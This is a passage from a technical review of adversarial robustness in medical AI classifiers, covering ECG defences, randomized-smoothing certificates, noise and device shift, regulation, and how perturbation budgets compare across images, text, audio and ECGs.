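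For CPSC 2018, they removed leads V3 to V6 because these "can be obtained from other leads". However, a recorder calculates only four leads from others, the limb leads III, aVR, aVL and aVF. If the description is accurate, the network lost four independent views of the heart and kept several redundant ones.

### Separating the heartbeat from its background

Jia and Liao, who developed SCAR, designed CPR, a defence that represents each ECG with two separate codes. The content code must contain what is needed to redraw the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and the style code must contain the rest. During training, CPR creates a new ECG from the content code of one recording and the style code of another, then checks that it can recover the same content code from the new ECG. It also trains the content code to stay the same under a one-step attack, which is a form of adversarial training that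 takes little compute.

The CPR experiments used PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs, with its standard division into ten parts. All of a patient's recordings are in the same part, so no patient appears in both the training and test data. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Method | No attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the input | 0.796 | 0.541 |
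| CardioDefense (noise removal) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smoothed attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

CPR recovered a little over a third of the performance lost to the attack. Adversarial training recovered more than two thirds, with practically the same score on unaltered recordings. The comparison favours adversarial training, because its training used the same kind of attack as the test.

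They don't state the budget for these results. A separate graph covers attack strengths from 0 to 0.1 but gives no unit. They also don't describe an attack designed to fool the content code, which is the obvious target.

The mathematical argument for CPR is that an ideal content code ignores every change outside the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves. Such a code offers no protection when the attacker alters the waves, as a smoothed attack can. In one test, a network that used the mask marking these waves scored 0.533 under attack, no better than ordinary training. A version of CPR without the consistency check on swapped codes scored 0.273, far worse than no defence. The benefit therefore seems to come from the training rules rather than the focus on the heartbeat.

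### Extra training on borderline cases

Adversarial examples can also help when data is scarce. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find children whose left ventricle pumps too weakly. The children's hospital that supplied the data treats many patients with congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth), but most hospitals have far fewer recordings of such children.

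In each round of training, the program selects the 30% of recordings that the network classifies with the least certainty and alters them to make them harder to classify. It converts each ECG into a compact code, changes the code and converts it back, rather than changing the voltages directly. The conversion back tends to produce realistic ECGs because the program learned it from real ones.

The training data contained 124,265 ECGs from 49,158 patients, and the test data contained 54,230 ECGs from 21,068 patients. Exactly 70% of the patients were in the training data, which strongly suggests that the researchers split the data by patient.

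The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The main task was to detect patients whose left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. AUROC was 0.94 with all the training data and 0.88 with a tenth of it. Adversarial training on that tenth brought AUROC to within 0.03 of the full-data result.

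The gains were larger for patients with pacemakers, whose heartbeats look very different. With a tenth of the data, the score for detecting the weakest hearts (30% or less) rose from 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 with all the data.

Yang and colleagues use "robust" to mean that the network works with little data. They didn't attack the finished network, so these results are not evidence of adversarial robustness. The alterations used in training were probably smaller than intended. The limit on them is 0.5, in units of the code, but 20 steps of 0.001 can move a value at most 0.02 from where it started.

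### Why these defences can't be ranked

The four studies report different measures: accuracy, a combined score, F1 and AUROC. Their datasets have different classes and numbers of leads, and the same budget allows different changes in voltage. On a lead scaled so that its tallest peak is 1, a budget of 0.025 is 25 µV if that peak is 1 mV, but 50 µV if it is 2 mV. The attacks also differ so much in quality that a high score may only mean that the attack was poor.

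| Defence | Attack fitted to the defence? | Budget in physical units? | Smoothed attacks tested? | Patients kept separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of different networks | Yes for accuracy, no for uncertainty | Probably µV for PhysioNet, no for CPSC 2018 | Yes | Not stated |
| CASLCNet | No | No | Yes | Almost certainly not for MIT-BIH |
| CPR | None described | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borderline-case training | No attack on the finished network | No | No, smoothing used only in training | Apparently yes |

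Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. In both studies that compared several defences with adversarial training, adversarial training gave the best results under attack, alone or combined with decorrelation. It lowered clean accuracy by 22 points on CPSC 2018 but hardly at all on PTB-XL. The SCAR experiments showed that it may also fail against attacks unlike those used in training.

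### Certifying a radius with random noise

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried. With randomized smoothing, researchers can instead prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the classifier's answer. The method replaces random words in text and adds random noise to signals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first exact account of how much protection adding noise provides.

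As with text, an ordinary classifier votes on many altered copies of the input, and the most common answer wins. Each value of the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, its share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) .$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. The leading class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

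$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) .$$

For example, if σ is 50 µV and the vote share is 97.7%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2, so $R$ is about 100 µV. A perturbation with a norm of 50 µV could lower the leading class's share to 84%, but one with a norm of 100 µV or more might change the answer.

The program has to estimate the vote share. In the procedure described in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), it uses a first set of noisy copies to identify the leading class and a second set to calculate a cautious lower limit for that class's share. If the limit is not above one half, the program gives no answer. Even if 1,000 copies all agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, so $R$ can't exceed about 2.5σ.

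The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic produces false certificates, and proposes a correction.

For ECGs, the larger difficulty is that the ℓ2 norm adds up the change over the whole recording. If the attacker changes all 9,000 samples of a 30-second recording equally, a norm of 100 µV allows only about 1 µV per sample. Han's budget of 10 µV per sample allows a norm of up to 949 µV. To certify robustness to a change that large with 1,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 385 µV, nearly four times the height of a typical P wave. Few classifiers could recognise AF reliably through that noise.

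Slow drift has a large norm because it affects every sample. A smooth wave with amplitude $A$ has a norm of about $67A$ over these 9,000 samples, so a certificate with a radius of 100 µV covers a drift of only 1.5 µV. A drift of 20 µV has a norm of about 1,340 µV, far outside the certified range. The certificate would therefore still be correct if the network mistook a normal rhythm for AF whenever the trace drifted by 20 µV, even though a doctor would see nothing wrong with the trace.

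Simply enlarging the radius could allow changes that matter medically. An attacker allowed a perturbation with a norm of 949 µV could spread it evenly across the recording, or could raise the ST segment by 0.1 mV in three heartbeats and leave the rest unchanged.

A better approach may be to shape the noise to suit the signal. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that use more noise in some directions than in others. If $\sigma_i$ is the noise in direction $i$, the certificate covers every perturbation for which

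$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A) .$$

The directions can be frequencies instead of individual samples. If the noisy copies included random drifts with a typical amplitude of 0.5 mV and the leading class still received 97.7% of the votes, the certificate would cover drifts of up to about 1 mV. The noise at frequencies that carry medical information could stay small.

Few results have been published for randomized smoothing on ECGs. Jia and Liao say that CPR "matches the certified robustness" of randomized smoothing, but they didn't calculate a certified radius for either method. The 0.632 in their table is only the F1 score under a smoothed attack. The smoothed classifier also did slightly better than the ordinary one on unaltered recordings, which suggests that they used little noise. If so, any certified radius would have been small.

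### Ordinary noise and changes of equipment

A classifier that resists attacks can still fail on a poor recording. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) ran an early systematic test of this in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. They took recordings from 2,678 people with a normal ECG, AF or ST depression, filtered out as much existing noise as possible, and added recorded baseline wander, electrode movement, motion noise or all three. The combined noise had between a tenth and a third of the signal's power.

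The researchers turned one lead of each recording into a picture and classified it with a network first trained on photographs. The picture was either a scalogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, or an attractor, which shows the shape of the heartbeat but not its rate.

| Training and test data | Scalogram F1 | Attractor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean test | 0.79 | 0.70 |
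| Noisy training, noisy test | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Clean training, noisy test | About 0.1 lower than on clean data | Almost 0.2 lower than on clean data |

Networks trained on noisy recordings lost less than 0.05 when tested on clean ones. Venton and colleagues therefore recommend including noise in the training data unless developers know how future recordings will be filtered.

Baseline wander lowered the score by less than 0.04, even for networks trained on clean data. The effect was small partly because some recordings lasted less than ten seconds, too short for much drift, and because the attractor method removes drift. When networks trained on clean data were tested on noisy data, their performance fell most on normal ECGs, so noise could cause many false alarms in a screening programme.

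Venton and colleagues suggest that turning an ECG into a picture might also protect against adversarial attacks, because tiny changes to the signal would hardly alter the picture, but they didn't test this. An attacker who knows how the program draws the picture could include that step when computing the gradient, so the protection might disappear.

Newer ECG classifiers often build on foundation models, like the EEG models that Širca and colleagues tested with added noise. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) examined whether ECG models' diagnoses depend on the machine that made the recording.

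They used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from two devices at one site. On one device 82% of the ECGs were normal, and on the other only 29%. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the device instead of the disease. To detect this, they trained one simple classifier on the data as it was and a control classifier on data weighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the test recordings to reverse the relationship, and measured

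$$G = D_{\text{exposed}} - D_{\text{control}} ,$$

where $D$ is the fall in AUROC when the relationship reverses. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

For the model ECGFounder, $G$ was 0.023. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation of each ECG lowered $G$ by 91% and AUROC by 0.004. For a smaller model, CLEF-Small, $G$ was 0.060. The same method lowered $G$ by 63% but AUROC by 0.039, because the removed direction also contained information about the disease. Mussabayeva and colleagues had set 0.01 as the largest acceptable drop in AUROC, so they rejected the method for CLEF-Small.

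These effects may have little to do with the hardware. A classifier that used only age, sex and the year of the recording had a $G$ of 0.061, so the devices differed mainly in which patients they recorded and when. Either way, a classifier's accuracy could fall when a hospital changes its equipment or starts treating different patients, even without any noise or attack. But the effects are small compared with the losses under adversarial attack.

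### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these systems include AI in medical devices that need an independent body's approval before sale, as most diagnostic software does. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and the article lists adversarial examples among them.

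Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a test attack or a minimum robust accuracy. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist for ECGs, a developer has to decide what counts as appropriate robustness and justify the choice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses adversarial robustness mainly through guidance, which is not legally binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to make a model give a wrong answer, among the threats developers should consider. Its general cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model and security testing, including attempts to break into the device. Like the EU, the FDA sets no numerical standard for adversarial robustness.

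In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, training and test data must be independent, and developers should consider whether the two share patients, recording methods or sites. A test set would not meet that standard if it included heartbeats from patients in the training data, as the MIT-BIH test set almost certainly did.

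## Experiments that attack several modalities, and a common scale

Most researchers attack one modality, or kind of input, at a time, so their results don't show whether image, text or ECG classifiers are easiest to attack. A few groups have attacked several modalities in the same study, which makes comparison easier, but only if the attacks are equally thorough.

In *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a DistilBERT spam filter. PGD with a budget of 0.15 lowered accuracy on the digits from 98.63% to 32.47%. For the text, they made changes chosen in advance, such as "netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase, and none of the spam messages they tried got past the filter. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the modality, but they searched for damaging changes only on the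 digits. A fair counterpart to the misspellings would have been random noise on the digits.

### Attacking both inputs of one medical system

*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system that classifies patients as normal or abnormal from chest X-rays and written reports. The data came from Indiana University and had 3,999 entries, each with a front view, a side view and a report. SE-ResNet-154, an image network, processed the X-rays, and Bio_ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital records, processed the reports.

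The experiment combined the two networks in three ways. Early fusion joins their internal features and trains the combined model as a whole. Late fusion trains two classifiers separately, then a small final layer that weighs their predictions. Ensemble fusion adds the two classifiers' scores.

The image attacks were FGSM and ten steps of PGD, with budgets of 8/255 and 0.2. The images Mozhegova and colleagues show are obviously distorted at 0.2. The text attacks replaced 20% or 40% of the words with synonyms, or deleted half the words. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

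| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 |
| PGD on images, 8/255 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 |
| PGD on images, 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 |
| Synonyms in text | 49.6 | 33.04 | 57.22 |
| Half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 |
| PGD at 8/255 and synonyms | 12.54 | 31.34 | 0.7 |

At a budget of 8/255, the text was the weaker input with early and late fusion, but the images were weaker with ensemble fusion. At 0.2, the images were also weaker with early fusion. Which input is weaker therefore depends on the budget and on how the system combines its inputs, even when the patients and the types of network stay the same.

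The late fusion results show why. Under PGD at 8/255, the image classifier on its own scored zero, but the combined system still scored 92.25, so its final layer must have learned to rely almost entirely on the text. This is unsurprising, because the text included the radiologist's "impression", a short conclusion such as "No acute pulmonary disease", which often gave the answer.

Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining modalities makes a system more robust. Their results support this for attacks on the images. For attacks on the text, late fusion scored slightly lower than the text classifier alone (33.04 against 37.32 with synonyms, and 79.68 against 81.08 with deleted words).

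The image attack was also weaker than it could have been. With late fusion and a budget of 0.2, FGSM lowered the score to 79.05 and PGD only to 83.51, although the budget allowed PGD the same perturbation as FGSM. The budget is ambiguous, because the researchers rescaled the X-rays and don't say whether the budget applies before or after rescaling. If it applies after, their 8/255 is only about 2/255 of the original brightness range.

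The text attacks may change a report's meaning so much that its original label no longer applies. In one altered report the lungs "are brighten", and in another they "are authorize". A radiologist might still work out the diagnosis from the rest of the report, but the study didn't test this. Deleting words is riskier, since removing "No" from "No acute pulmonary disease" reverses the finding. The F1 scores of about 80 after deletion are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. About 64% of the entries are abnormal, so if "abnormal" is the class that F1 measures, a program that always answered "abnormal" would score 78.

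### The same budget for six kinds of data

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked three unified encoders, using the same numerical budgets for every modality. Unified encoders turn pictures, sounds and other inputs into vectors in one shared space. To classify an input, the program picks the class whose reference vector has the highest cosine similarity to the input's vector.

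The six modalities include event data, which come from a camera that records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, and point clouds, which are lists of positions on the surface of a three-dimensional object. The table shows the accuracy under AutoAttack of UniBind, the only one of the three encoders that handled all six modalities.

| Data | Dataset | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
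|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ImageNet | 82.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Photographs of places | Places365 | 38.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Video | UCF-101 | 74.3% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
| Video | MSR-VTT | 34.7% | 17.0% | 13.7% |
| Event camera | N-ImageNet | 12.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Point clouds | ModelNet40 | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Thermal images | LLVIP | 72.9% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Audio | ESC-50 | 70.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |

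Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual data such as audio and point clouds are especially vulnerable. The point-cloud results support this, but the audio results don't. At a perturbation size of 2/255, UniBind lost less of its original accuracy on audio (89%) than on ImageNet photographs (95%).

The order of the modalities also changes with the encoder. UniBind was most robust on video at 8/255. Video was the worst modality for LanguageBind, whose accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 71.5% to 0.4% at only 2/255, while it still classified 21.3% of thermal images correctly.

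A budget of 8/255 also means something different for each kind of data. In a photograph, it allows a change of up to eight brightness steps. In a point cloud with coordinates from −1 to 1, it lets the attacker move every point by up to 1.6% of the object's full width along each axis, which could make a smooth tabletop rough. In a sound wave with values from −1 to 1, it allows a disturbance about 30 decibels below the loudest possible sound. Loud music might hide that disturbance, but it would be an audible hiss in a silent passage.

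Audio researchers can use this difference to hide an attack. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes work that hid perturbations using psychoacoustic masking, in which a louder sound keeps people from hearing a quieter one. A fixed limit on the change to each audio value does not reflect masking.

The accuracies aren't directly comparable either. The thermal dataset has only two classes, "person" and "background", so guessing would score about 50%, compared with 0.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Liao and colleagues also ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks on the thermal images. They left out the other two, which are targeted, because the task has only two classes.

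Their defence results are harder to trust. They added a small network after UniBind's encoder and trained it on attacked inputs. In one version, accuracy on thermal images was 74.5% without an attack, 93.0% at 2/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. On point clouds, it rose from 31.0% without an attack to 61.5% at 8/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the attack budget grows or exceed clean accuracy, so the true figures at 8/255 are at most 74.5% for thermal images and 31.0% for point clouds.

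The likely explanation is that the test perturbations targeted the encoder without the added network. That network could learn to recognise traces of the attack and undo its effect, which would be particularly easy with two classes. A proper test would attack the encoder and the added network together.

### Converting the budgets

Most researchers who attack several modalities measure the changes to each in its own unit. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, studied CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space. They allowed each image value to change by up to 2/255 and each text to change by one character. With one character changed, the ordinary model classified 44.5% of news texts correctly, and a version they had trained against such changes classified 63.3% correctly.

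Other units are no easier to convert. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) limits text changes to 10% of the words or word fragments and audio changes to 0.01 per value. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers models that use the position of each piece of text on a page. The attacker may move a text's bounding box as long as the overlap between the old and new boxes is at least 60% of the area they cover together. A box that moves only sideways can therefore shift by up to a quarter of its width.

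The simplest common scale is the relative size of the change. A budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of an image's brightness range. Ten microvolts is 1% of a 1 mV R wave (the main peak of the QRS complex), or 0.1 mm on standard ECG paper. Changing ten words in a fifty-word text alters 20% of the words. By this measure, the text attack is by far the largest and the ECG attack is the smallest.

But each percentage has a different denominator. The image percentage is relative to the full range from black to white, and the ECG percentage is relative to the height of one tall peak. The same 10 µV is 10% of a 0.1 mV P wave. The text percentage is the share of words changed, regardless of how much each one changed. If the attacker alters one letter in each of the ten words and the text has 300 characters, the change affects 20% of the words but 3.3% of the characters.

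Counting changed values in an image or ECG would reverse the order, since PGD can change all of them. Other attacks can change very few values. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing a single pixel produced adversarial examples from nearly all the types of medical image tested. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32×32 image, but the attacker may be able to change it from black to white.

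### A signal-to-noise ratio for images and ECGs

A signal-to-noise ratio, with the perturbation as the noise, is a better measure for images and ECGs because it uses the whole signal. Zhang and colleagues used the same calculation for EEG. A lower ratio means a stronger perturbation.

For the image, assume that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.25^2}{(8/255)^2} \approx 18\ \text{dB}.$$

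For the ECG, assume a flat line with a triangular QRS complex 1 mV high and 0.1 seconds wide, repeated every 0.8 seconds. The root mean square voltage, which is the square root of the average squared voltage, is then about 0.204 mV. For a budget of 10 µV, the ratio is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.204^2}{0.01^2} \approx 26\ \text{dB}.$$

On this scale, the image perturbation is stronger by 8 dB, meaning it has about six times as much power relative to its signal. This result depends on counting only variation around the average brightness as the image's signal. If we include the average, taken as 0.47, the image's signal-to-perturbation ratio rises to about 25 dB and most of the difference disappears.

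The ECG's ratio also changes from one part of the heartbeat to another, which a single ratio for the whole recording doesn't show. It is about 35 dB during the QRS complex but only 15 dB during a triangular P wave 0.1 mV high. If the diagnosis depends on the P wave, as it can in atrial fibrillation, the ECG perturbation is stronger relative to the signal than the image perturbation, whose ratio is 18 dB.

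Text has no comparable ratio. A computer stores each word as a number, but the numbers are only labels, so the difference between the numbers for "good" and "bad" doesn't measure the size of the substitution. Renumbering the vocabulary would change these differences without changing the text.

Measuring distances between word vectors instead would give the same edit a different size in another network, because the vectors would be different. The distance also wouldn't show whether the edit matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that changing one character can turn one English word into another, which can make an image generator draw a different object. For some of their tests, they therefore rejected any change that created a new English word.

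### The ranking depends on the measure

The next table compares the three budgets using the calculations above and the tests on people from earlier sections. The human results for text come from TextFooler or the nine-attack survey, not from texts with exactly ten changed words.

| Measure | Image, 8/255 | Text, 10 words in 50 | ECG, 10 µV | Strongest by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size | 3.1% of range | 20% of words | 1% of R wave | Text |
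| Signal-to-noise ratio | 18 dB | None | 26 dB | Image |
| People correctly spotting the alteration | Not tested | 69% for TextFooler | 95% for plain PGD, 62% when smoothed | ECG with plain PGD |
| Effect on the label people give | Accuracy 21 to 25 points lower | Accuracy 17 points lower, or 3 for TextFooler | 1.4% of pairs judged to have changed class | Image |

The ECG budget is the smallest in relative terms, but the two doctors spotted plain PGD more reliably than readers spotted TextFooler. When the perturbation was smoothed, the doctors spotted it less reliably than readers spotted TextFooler. The two tests also differed in that only the doctors had the original for comparison.

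The last row seems to contradict the earlier finding that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, compared with 22% to 44% of attacked texts, because those image and text figures have different denominators. The 10% is a share of the whole test set, including images on which the attack failed, while the text survey used only successful attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images among the 2,629 that their network misclassified under attack, or 28%, which is within the range for text.

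Even this comparison is limited, because a lucky guess is more likely with two sentiment labels than with ten image classes, and because the images came from an attack on an unusually robust network.

Researchers could match budgets by their effect on people rather than by their size. For each modality, they could find the largest budget at which people who haven't seen the originals still give, say, 95% of altered inputs the same label, and then compare classifiers at those budgets. The number of classes and the quality of the attacks would still differ, but attackers would have similar freedom to damage the content.

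### Why chest X-rays need their own budgets

A perturbation budget chosen for photographs may be wrong even for other kinds of images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested classifiers of 18 diseases with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Their main tests used 25 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

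One X-ray can show several diseases, so the score is how many of a classifier's top $k$ diagnoses matched the top $k$ correct ones. The table gives the results for six classifiers with the same architecture but different training data. All the test images came from the NIH collection.

| Training data | Top diagnosis correct under attack | Match among top three |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 21.41% |
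| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.78% | 32.12% |

The NIH classifier was the most robust when judged by its top diagnosis, while the PadChest classifier was the most robust when judged by its top three. The choice of test images mattered just as much. The NIH classifier's top diagnosis was correct for 34.38% of attacked CheXpert images but only 3.31% of attacked PadChest images. Robust accuracy also counts ordinary errors, so some of these differences may have existed before the attack. Still, the 16 earlier studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed each used only one X-ray dataset, which could easily have given misleading results.

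The attack was also too weak in some cases. Accuracy for the top diagnosis rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget increased, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger budgets. When they aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur together with the original diagnosis, the NIH classifier's accuracy fell from 13.78% to 2.69%.

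A smaller budget makes sense for X-rays because radiologists look for areas that are slightly lighter or darker than they should be. Suppose a small lump in the lung is 10 brightness steps out of 255 lighter than the tissue around it. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could darken the lump by eight steps and lighten its surroundings by eight, leaving the lump six steps darker. The altered image would no longer contain the evidence for the lump, so a classifier that stopped reporting it might be right. With a budget of 1/255, the lump would still be at least eight steps lighter.

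As with the ST segment, the budget must be less than half the original difference, which is 5/255 here, to keep the lump lighter than its surroundings. A fainter lump would need a smaller budget. Radiologists can adjust the display so that a narrow band of greys fills the whole brightness range. If that band is a quarter of the original range, a change of eight steps becomes 32 steps on the screen.

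*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* cites earlier work suggesting that medical images may be easier to attack than photographs, partly because they are standardised and diseased areas blend into the background. If so, the same features could make it easier for a small perturbation to change the correct diagnosis. A higher attack success rate at 8/255 would then be weak evidence that medical classifiers are less robust, unless radiologists had checked that the correct diagnosis was unchanged.

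As with ECGs, such a check would need radiologists to read the unaltered originals too, because they make many mistakes even without an attack. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists had a 32% error rate when interpreting abnormal chest X-rays.
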